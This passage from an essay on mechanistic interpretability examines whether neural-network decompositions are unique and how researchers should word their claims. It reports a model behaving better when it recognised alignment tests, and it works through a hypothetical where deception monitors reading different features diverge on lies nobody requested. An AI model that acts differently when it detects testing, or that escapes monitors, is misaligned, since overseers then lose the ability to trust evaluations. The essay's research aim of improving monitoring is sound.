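This comparison won't always produce a winner. Say algorithm P reaches 90% with a rotation and 92% with a small non-linear map, while algorithm Q reaches 70% with the rotation and 99% with the non-linear map. P is better if we care most about simple maps, and Q if we care most about accuracy. We could convert simplicity and accuracy into bits, but the answer would again depend on the choice of code.

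Many researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps. This is reasonable because each layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so it can read a linear variable in one step. But a network might store something important nonlinearly. Suppose a single number in the activation records a symbol by its sign and the symbol's position by its size, so that position 1 gives −1 or 1 and position 2 gives −2 or 2. No threshold on this number separates the two positions, because −1 and 1 both lie between −2 and 2. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the number doesn't record position, even though its absolute value gives the position.

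That a particular network stores a particular variable linearly is a hypothesis researchers can test, for example by checking whether later layers respond to the linear readout.

### Accounting for what a circuit leaves out

An explanation can predict the network's output while ignoring half the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers should have to give a causal justification for anything an explanation leaves out. Causal abstraction requires an explanation to account for all the network's internal states, whereas common tests check only the parts the explanation mentions.

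Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a formal version for circuits, called completeness. Let M be the network, C a circuit within it, and F a score for how well something does the task. For every set K of components in C, the difference

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In other words, damaging the circuit should have the same effect as damaging the network in the same place.

The small network outputs 1 if either of its two copies of the input, A or B, is 1. The circuit containing only A is always right. If we remove A from this circuit, nothing remains and it is right half the time, but if we remove A from the network, B still gives the right answer every time. These accuracies differ by 0.5, so the circuit is incomplete. For the circuit containing both A and B, the difference is 0 whichever nodes we remove.

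Completeness alone does not exclude unnecessary components, because the whole network is always a complete circuit. Minimality excludes them by requiring every component to matter in at least one damaged version of the circuit. A and B both meet this requirement, since each matters once the other is removed. Together, completeness and minimality select the circuit with both nodes.

This is evidence of truth in the ordinary sense, because whether the network has a backup component is a fact we can discover by experiment. But a circuit with 30 components has about a billion sets K, so researchers can test only a sample. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that there may be no circuit that satisfies faithfulness, completeness and minimality at once. Completeness also doesn't establish what the components mean. The two conflicting readings of the XOR circuit are equally complete because they include the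 same neurons.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition applies the completeness requirement to the network's weights. Sparse autoencoders split activations into parts, but they don't show which weights did what to produce those activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a method of splitting the weights themselves that needs less compute than the main earlier method and is less sensitive to the choice of settings. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

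They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, which they call subcomponents. Each one has two vectors, v and u. Given an activation x, it measures how far x extends along v and writes the result along u, so its output is (v·x)u. A good decomposition should meet four requirements:

- the parts add up to the network's actual weights;
- the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input;
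- removing the unneeded parts, in any combination, leaves the output almost unchanged;
- each part is as simple as possible.

To enforce the third requirement, a separate network estimates how important each part is for an input, as a number g from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the part by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the part stays as it is. If g is 0, r can remove it wholly or partly. An optimiser searches for the values of r that do the most damage, and training adjusts the parts and their importance estimates to withstand it.

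This is a much harder test than checking a circuit by itself, because if the method wrongly labels a backup mechanism as unneeded, the search can remove it along with whatever else would have compensated.

However, the rule can't be applied without limit. Suppose 100 unused mechanisms each add noise of 0.1 or −0.1 to a result. The noise mostly cancels, leaving a total with a magnitude of about 1. If half the contributions are positive, an optimiser that removes only the negative ones can raise the total to 5 and change the output, although the network wasn't using any of these mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the optimiser use the same values of r for many inputs, so that it can exploit lasting faults but not the noise on a single input. They have good reasons for this limit, but it means the researchers' choice partly determines which parts count as unneeded.

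### Whether a parameter decomposition is unique

Requiring the parts of a decomposition to sum to the network's weights is strict, but many decompositions still meet this requirement. For example, a weight matrix that leaves every activation in a plane unchanged can be written as the sum of two parts, each of which copies the activation's component along one of the original axes. The same matrix can also be written as the sum of two parts that do this for axes rotated by 45 degrees.

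Whether the requirements favor one decomposition may depend on the data. For the input (3, 0), one of the original parts produces the whole output and the other outputs zero. The turned parts output (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), and the network needs both. If every input lies along one of the original axes, the requirements favor the original parts because the network needs fewer of them at a time. If inputs are spread over the whole plane, almost all of them need two parts under either decomposition, so the requirements favor neither. Sparse dictionaries have the same limit, so decomposing weights instead of activations doesn't remove it.

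Experimental results are fairly encouraging. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that decomposes only the weights a model uses on chosen prompts. On the same four-layer language model, runs with different seeds agreed strongly. The researchers also decomposed the model for two prompts, one about the Python library numpy and one about pandas, first separately and then together. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate ones. The researchers caution that subcomponents could match or fail to match for several reasons. Bushnaq and colleagues allow that a network may have a space of equally faithful decompositions.

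They call parts that meet all four requirements strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but add that this assumes real networks have such mechanisms. A decomposition of the weights at least concerns the objects that do the computing, so it predicts the effects of editing them. Bushnaq and colleagues used theirs to change by hand how the model predicts emotions. A successful edit supports the claim that the chosen weights matter for that behaviour, but it doesn't rule out that a different division of the weights would have allowed the same edit.

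### Agreement between runs and between models

The seed experiments on sparse autoencoders showed that runs that agree can share the same error. Agreement between different models might be stronger evidence. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues went further with the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. They suggest this happens because fewer representations work for a network that must solve many tasks, larger networks are better able to find them, and training favours simple solutions. On this view, images and text are different projections of the same world, and a good enough learner should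 recover that world from either.

Agreement between models is weak evidence for this view if we would expect them to agree even if the view were false. Most large models learn from overlapping collections of text and photographs, using similar architectures and optimisers, and this could explain why they agree. There may also be a selection effect, because researchers easily notice familiar features such as edge detectors, which are close to the best possible way of encoding images. They are less likely to report the odd combinations of properties that many neurons respond to, which may differ between models.

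Supporters can reply that they never expected a single dataset to be enough, and that models should converge as their data become more varied. Satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would constrain a model far more than photographs alone. A critic can answer that people chose what to measure and built the instruments in all of these cases. Even so, agreement between models with very different data and architectures would be better evidence than agreement between similar models, and closer to the independent counts of molecules that persuaded Poincaré.

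Even if the hypothesis were true, it would not let us choose between decompositions. Researchers often compare two models by checking whether they place the same items close together. Rotating all of a model's activations leaves every distance unchanged, so even perfect agreement on this measure would not determine which axes we should use to describe either model. The hypothesis is also about whether representations match the world, whereas a decomposition is a claim about one network. A network may rely on a shortcut that no other network has learned, and a correct decomposition would have to include it.

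### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect the qualities that philosophers of science think make one theory better than another, define most of them mathematically, and argue that interpretability researchers should use them to choose between explanations. They call a quality an explanatory virtue only if it makes an explanation more likely to be true. They give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation predicts data that weren't available when it was proposed. An explanation is hard to vary if small changes make it worse, so researchers can't easily adjust it to fit results that conflict with it.

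The list is useful for criticising a method. For example, Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that some SAE features have little effect on the network's output, so their activations are almost free parameters. They also complain that researchers enlarge dictionaries without clear justification, and that circuit studies rarely look for components that explain several tasks at once.

The paper's criteria help much less with decompositions that make the same predictions. As the paper defines them, accuracy, precision, unification and fruitfulness depend only on the probability an explanation gives to data, so two explanations that give every possible observation the same probability tie on all four. The paper measures how hard an explanation is to vary by the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity, and requires that no small change raise this score. On ordinary inputs, the circuit with only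 A and the circuit with only B score the same, and no small change improves either score. That leaves simplicity, which depends on the code, along with prior beliefs and appeals to general laws.

Unification can still help less formally. If the same parts appear in explanations of many tasks, researchers can try new experiments, such as copying an activation from one task into another. Unification led researchers to run an experiment of this kind on Llama, and that experiment provided the evidence that the model uses ordinary addition to count months.

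Choosing between explanations too soon can also mean rejecting one that is partly right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi open with the dispute over matrices and cosets and describe the two accounts as inconsistent. Each account turned out to describe part of the same structure, so choosing the one with more explanatory virtues would have discarded the other part.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) offer a more direct standard in a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour, and that a researcher's explanation is faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations. This standard rules out an explanation that gets the right outputs through the wrong intermediate steps, but it doesn't decide between two sets of axes, because both describe exactly the same activations.

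### Usefulness for a stated task

Researchers may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict or control the network, and they recommend stating such aims explicitly. An engineer who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology can prefer the decomposition that does this with the least damage to everything else. Another engineer who wants to monitor the model for deception may prefer a different decomposition without disagreeing with the first about any fact.

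A decomposition's success at a practical task is some evidence that it is true, because it is hard to control a system reliably without identifying at least some of its causes. But that success needs to be compared with a baseline, since Korznikov and colleagues found that a fixed random dictionary was as useful as a trained one for detecting concepts.

### Evidence or convenience

Researchers can use most of these criteria to supply either kind of reason. The middle column of the table lists uses that meet Poincaré's demand for a reason beyond the need to choose.

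| Criterion | Gives evidence of truth when | Is a matter of convenience when |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | The description is far shorter than chance would allow | Rivals differ by a few bits, or the ranking changes with the code |
| Restricted alignment map | A simple map works in the trained network but not in random networks or for rival algorithms | We assume linearity without testing it |
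| Completeness | Experiments show that no omitted part does the same job | Rivals include the same parts and differ only in what they call them |
| Agreement with the weights | The parts add up to the weights and the unneeded ones really can be removed | Several ways of splitting the weights do this equally well |
| Stability across runs | Runs could have disagreed, and known shared errors can't explain why they agree | We fix the seed or add a constraint just to get one answer |
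| Recurrence across models | The models had different data and architectures | Shared training would have produced the agreement anyway |
| Explanatory virtues | They lead to a new prediction that succeeds | They rank explanations whose predictions are all the same |
| Usefulness | The decomposition beats random and rival ones on new cases | It suits one purpose, and another would suit a different purpose |

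## What may be claimed when several decompositions still fit?

Two or more decompositions can still tie on criteria such as description length and completeness. Researchers then have to decide how much to claim about the network. A realist would say that one decomposition is correct although nobody yet knows which, a pragmatist that any of them will do if it works, a pluralist that each answers a different question, and a structuralist that we know only what they have in common.

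### Realism and the strong feature hypothesis

A realist holds that a network has one correct decomposition, which present methods have yet to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi lean this way. They require the entities in a mechanistic explanation to be real, to the best of our knowledge. They defend this with a version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's no-miracles argument, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. They adapt it first to machine learning models and then to explanations of them.

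The argument from predictive success is weakest when several explanations succeed equally. If two incompatible circuits predict a network's behaviour equally well, at most one of them is the whole mechanism. The other must predict well for some other reason, and the first might too.

The strong feature hypothesis is a more specific form of realism. It holds that a network computes entirely with properties stored along directions in its activations, and that each direction has a single meaning, which a person could understand without studying the rest of the network. If both claims were true, a long enough list of features would describe the network completely, and researchers could look for danger by checking every item. Few people defend the hypothesis explicitly, but a plan to make a model safe by listing all its features depends on it. The weaker claim that networks store some properties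 along directions has much better support.

Critics have objected to both claims. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. If a network stored such a counter along a direction, that direction might correspond to nothing in the input or output, so nobody could tell what it meant from the texts that activate it. Longer lists of features can also be less accurate. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A dictionary with nine entries could have one for each combination, such as "red circle". Its codes would be sparser, with one active entry instead of two, but they would hide that the network handles colour and shape separately.

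A more basic objection is that a network may contain knowledge without storing it as separate items, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit knowledge. A chess program may choose one move over another because of a search through thousands of positions, and no single part of the program need contain the reason. Some knowledge has to be tacit. If a player could follow a rule only by consulting an inner statement of it, the player would need another rule for using that statement, and so on without end. A language model might pursue a goal tacitly, as bacteria act in ways that spread their genes without representing that aim. Even a complete list of the model's features would then omit the goal.

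Supporters can reply that representing features as directions suits much of what networks do. A network that combines concepts freely benefits from keeping them in separate subspaces, and a yes-or-no decision with a flat boundary depends on a single direction. Supporters can also say that some features are real but beyond human understanding. This gives up the claim that humans can understand every feature, and it makes the claim that features are directions harder to test. A structure that clearly has a function in the network but can't be split into separate directions would still count against that claim, and the circles on which some models place the days of the week may be an example. Supporters could widen the word "feature" to include circles, but the hypothesis would then rule out less.

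Realism could survive the failure of the strong feature hypothesis, because there are other kinds of facts about how a program computes, such as the fact that a chess program searches. Realists can also point to Llama's arithmetic, where a new experiment distinguished two accounts that had both predicted the right month. But a new experiment can distinguish two accounts only if they predict different results. If two sets of axes give the same prediction for every intervention, a realist who insists that one set is correct must accept that no test of the network could show which.

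### Pragmatism and two monitors

A pragmatist asks only that an explanation help us predict or control the network. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how the company's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now measures its progress on proxy tasks, objective tests chosen because success on them would suggest progress towards a larger goal.

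*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example from Anthropic. Existing alignment tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They could use the vector without showing that it was the model's only, or even main, representation of being tested.

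Proxy tasks can also expose a mistaken belief. The DeepMind team had expected classifiers built from a few sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. The team says it learned far more from such tests than from improvements in reconstruction and sparsity.

Pragmatism is harder to apply when two decompositions agree on all the data so far but imply different actions. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, a and b, and in every recorded conversation both are 1 when the model lies and 0 when it doesn't. The deception feature is a in one decomposition and b in the other. Here, a indicates whether the user has asked for a lie, while b determines whether the model tells one. The two have matched so far because the model has lied whenever it was asked to, and at no other time.

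| Conversation | a, b | Monitor that reads a | Monitor that reads b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer, no lie requested | 0, 0 | No alarm | No alarm |
| Lie on request | 1, 1 | Alarm | Alarm |
| Lie that nobody requested | 0, 1 | No alarm | Alarm |
| Honest answer despite a request to lie | 1, 0 | Alarm | No alarm |

Only the first two rows appear in the data, so the two monitors have identical records. The decompositions also imply different edits, but a researcher can try both. Setting a to 0 during a requested lie changes nothing, while setting b to 0 stops the lie.

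The experiment gives us a reason to prefer the monitor that reads b, but only if whatever controls lying on request also controls other lies. That condition is a claim about the model's mechanism, and the monitors' past success doesn't support it. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that success on a proxy task justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations under which that success would not carry over to the real goal. They point to edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt, and to steering vectors that become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

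The pragmatist has a stronger case when two decompositions predict the same result for every intervention. In the rotated-axes example, an engineer can choose whichever edit has the better result, and the network's future behaviour doesn't depend on which axes we call its features.

### When different questions have different answers

Pluralists hold that different decompositions are useful for answering different questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is pluralist about explanatory goals and denies that a network has a single correct explanation. But it treats finding the best explanation as an objective problem once researchers have fixed the queries, the admissible explanations and the measure of error.

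How precisely we need to identify a representation also depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that sorting inputs into two groups requires identifying it only up to an invertible linear map and a shift, since these keep a flat boundary flat. Steering may require the right subspace for a concept but not particular axes within it, while editing a piece of knowledge may require the individual elements. Two dictionaries that span the same plane with different elements could therefore work equally well for steering but lead to different edits. Joshi and colleagues leave open how much precision each task requires in practice.

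We can check whether two accounts answer different questions by comparing their predictions for the same experiment. An account of how a network combines several frequencies to add numbers needn't conflict with an account of what it does within one frequency. But the two readings of the XOR circuit both assign a meaning to neuron N1, and they predict different outputs when we change N1 alone. They therefore disagree about the same question, and that one experiment could settle the disagreement.

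A pluralist can also protect almost any account by finding a question that suits it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that researchers could choose a task on which their favourite explanation does best, and recommends that they report the choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption. Asking fewer questions doesn't break ties between explanations, because an explanation that answers all the questions also answers any subset of them.

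### Keeping what the decompositions share

A structuralist asserts only what all the fitting decompositions have in common. Joshi and colleagues interpret identifiability results this way. On their reading, a proof that a method recovers features up to order and scale establishes which relations stay the same when the features are reordered or rescaled, and we needn't also claim that the features are the hidden entities behind the data. They compare features to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometry. They also cite Poincaré as a forerunner, although the relations he considered true held between quantities that physicists could already measure.

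What the decompositions share depends on which experiments we can do. Joshi and colleagues imagine two iron filings, one magnetised. We can't tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but we can with a magnet. Similarly, a new intervention can split an equivalence class and let the structuralist claim more.

Sometimes the decompositions that fit have very little in common. In the small network with two copies of its input, A and B, the circuit containing only A and the circuit containing only B share no internal nodes. A structuralist who considered only these two circuits could say that one copy of the input is enough to produce the output, but could not say where that copy is.

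### When two interpretations are equivalent

Sun and Toneva formalize this idea. In their terms, an interpretation is an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail, and an implementation is a circuit that carries it out. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. Since few interpretations will be exactly equivalent, they also define a distance D between two interpretations, which is the largest distance from any implementation of either one to the nearest implementation of the other.

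Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate D from activations. Let d measure how badly linear maps convert one model's activations into the other's and back. Under some technical conditions, they prove that

(d − s) / (L + 1) ≤ D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + s + 2ω.

Here s allows for differences between the models' outputs and for imperfect representations, L limits how much a small change in a circuit can change its representation, and ω is the error in estimating distances between circuits from their representations. For each interpretation, κ is the largest distance between two of its implementations.

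The left side implies that very different activations have different interpretations. If d = 7, s = 1 and L = 2, D must be at least 2. The right side is less useful for vague interpretations, because a vague algorithm has many dissimilar implementations and therefore a large κ. If κ₁ and κ₂ are both 5, the theorem allows D to be 10 even when the two models have identical activations.

The practical test, called congruity, can be run without knowing the algorithm. We make variants of a model by changing parts that don't matter for the task, so the variants should still run the same algorithm. We then check whether one variant's activations are closer to another variant's or to a second model's. If the two models share an algorithm, the other variant should be closer about half the time. We repeat the comparison with the two models' roles swapped, then add the two shares of cases in which the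 variant of the same model was closer. Congruity is 1 minus the difference between this sum and 1. Two shares of 50% give a congruity of 1, two of 80% give 0.4, and two of 100% give 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known algorithms, checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the numbers and two that rely on counting or finding duplicates, and produced 100 transformers for each. Models with the same algorithm had high congruity with each other. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting group and the other two.

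They next compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in the same family also share training data and much of their design, so the result doesn't show that different algorithms caused the gap.

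In their last experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 across all tokens. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, but not for articles or prepositions. This fits their expectation that predicting those punctuation marks depends mainly on grammar. But congruity doesn't show what the shared algorithm is, and they acknowledge that this still has to be worked out.

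### Newman's objection

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we can learn only the structure of the physical world from science. He pointed out that if any relation counts, a collection of things has every structure that its size allows. Suppose a researcher claims only that a network contains seven units related in a cycle, like the days of the week. We can write the names of any seven neurons in a circle and say that each is related to the next, so the claim is true of every network with at least seven neurons.

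Sun and Toneva similarly prove that if we leave the level of detail open, any two models with the same outputs have equivalent interpretations, because we can describe both as a single step from input to output. Exact translations can also exist between detailed circuits, provided each circuit has a variable that doesn't affect its output. A single real number can encode a list of real numbers, so the unused variable in one circuit can store the intermediate values of the other. Their framework therefore fixes the level of detail and limits which alignment maps we may use.

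The usual reply to Newman is that the relations must hold between specified quantities that we can measure. A researcher could name seven directions in advance, one for each day of the week, and predict that replacing the Monday component of an activation with the Tuesday component will change the model's answer from Monday to Tuesday, and likewise for the other days. An arbitrary list of neurons would almost certainly fail this test. This reply is easier to give for neural networks than in physics, since researchers can record and change every activation in a network.

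It does mean the structuralist can no longer claim to know only structure, because the prediction is about particular directions and a particular intervention, and someone has to justify those choices. If we choose the directions after seeing the results, or allow any alignment map, we again have only relations that we can always find.

### Rewriting a claim about a feature

All four positions require researchers to report more than one successful decomposition. A realist needs to know which alternatives remain, and a pragmatist needs to know whether choosing between them would change what to do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore advises researchers to report the equivalence class of decompositions when the evidence doesn't single one out. This means describing which candidates they searched, what narrowed the list, and which claims hold for every remaining candidate.

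Researchers can narrow down the decompositions that still fit by restricting the candidates, for example to linear directions, or by running more experiments. They should report which decompositions they excluded by assumption and which by experiment. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, restrictions mainly help when many models fit the same observations, as with probes and sparse autoencoders, and experiments with new interventions mainly help when the network has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour.

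The wording of claims also matters. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They based this partly on verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the result reflects how papers are worded more than whether their findings are reliable.

Suppose a paper says, "Feature 7,204 is the model's representation of deception." With invented results, a more careful version might read:

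> We trained ten sparse autoencoders on layer 12, changing only the seed, and searched them for single directions that identified deceptive answers in 2,000 test conversations with at least 90% accuracy. Fourteen directions passed, including feature 7,204, and all lay close to one three-dimensional subspace. We assumed that features were linear and that few were active at once, and did not test other kinds of representation. Replacing an activation's component in this subspace with its average from honest conversations reduced deceptive answers from 40% to 12%. Doing the same in random three-dimensional subspaces left the rate between 38% and 41%. The fourteen directions gave different results on role-play, so we do not claim that they track deception rather than fiction.

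The original sentence singled out one of fourteen directions and gave it a name that the tests hadn't established. The new version's main claim is about the subspace, and it includes a warning about role-play for readers who want to build a monitor.

Not every study needs this much detail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which aims to suggest hypotheses rather than test them. Even a careful report covers only the candidates that the search found. If someone later found a fifteenth direction that detected deception equally well but lay outside the subspace, the researchers could no longer claim that all such directions lie close to it, but their result about changing the subspace would still stand.
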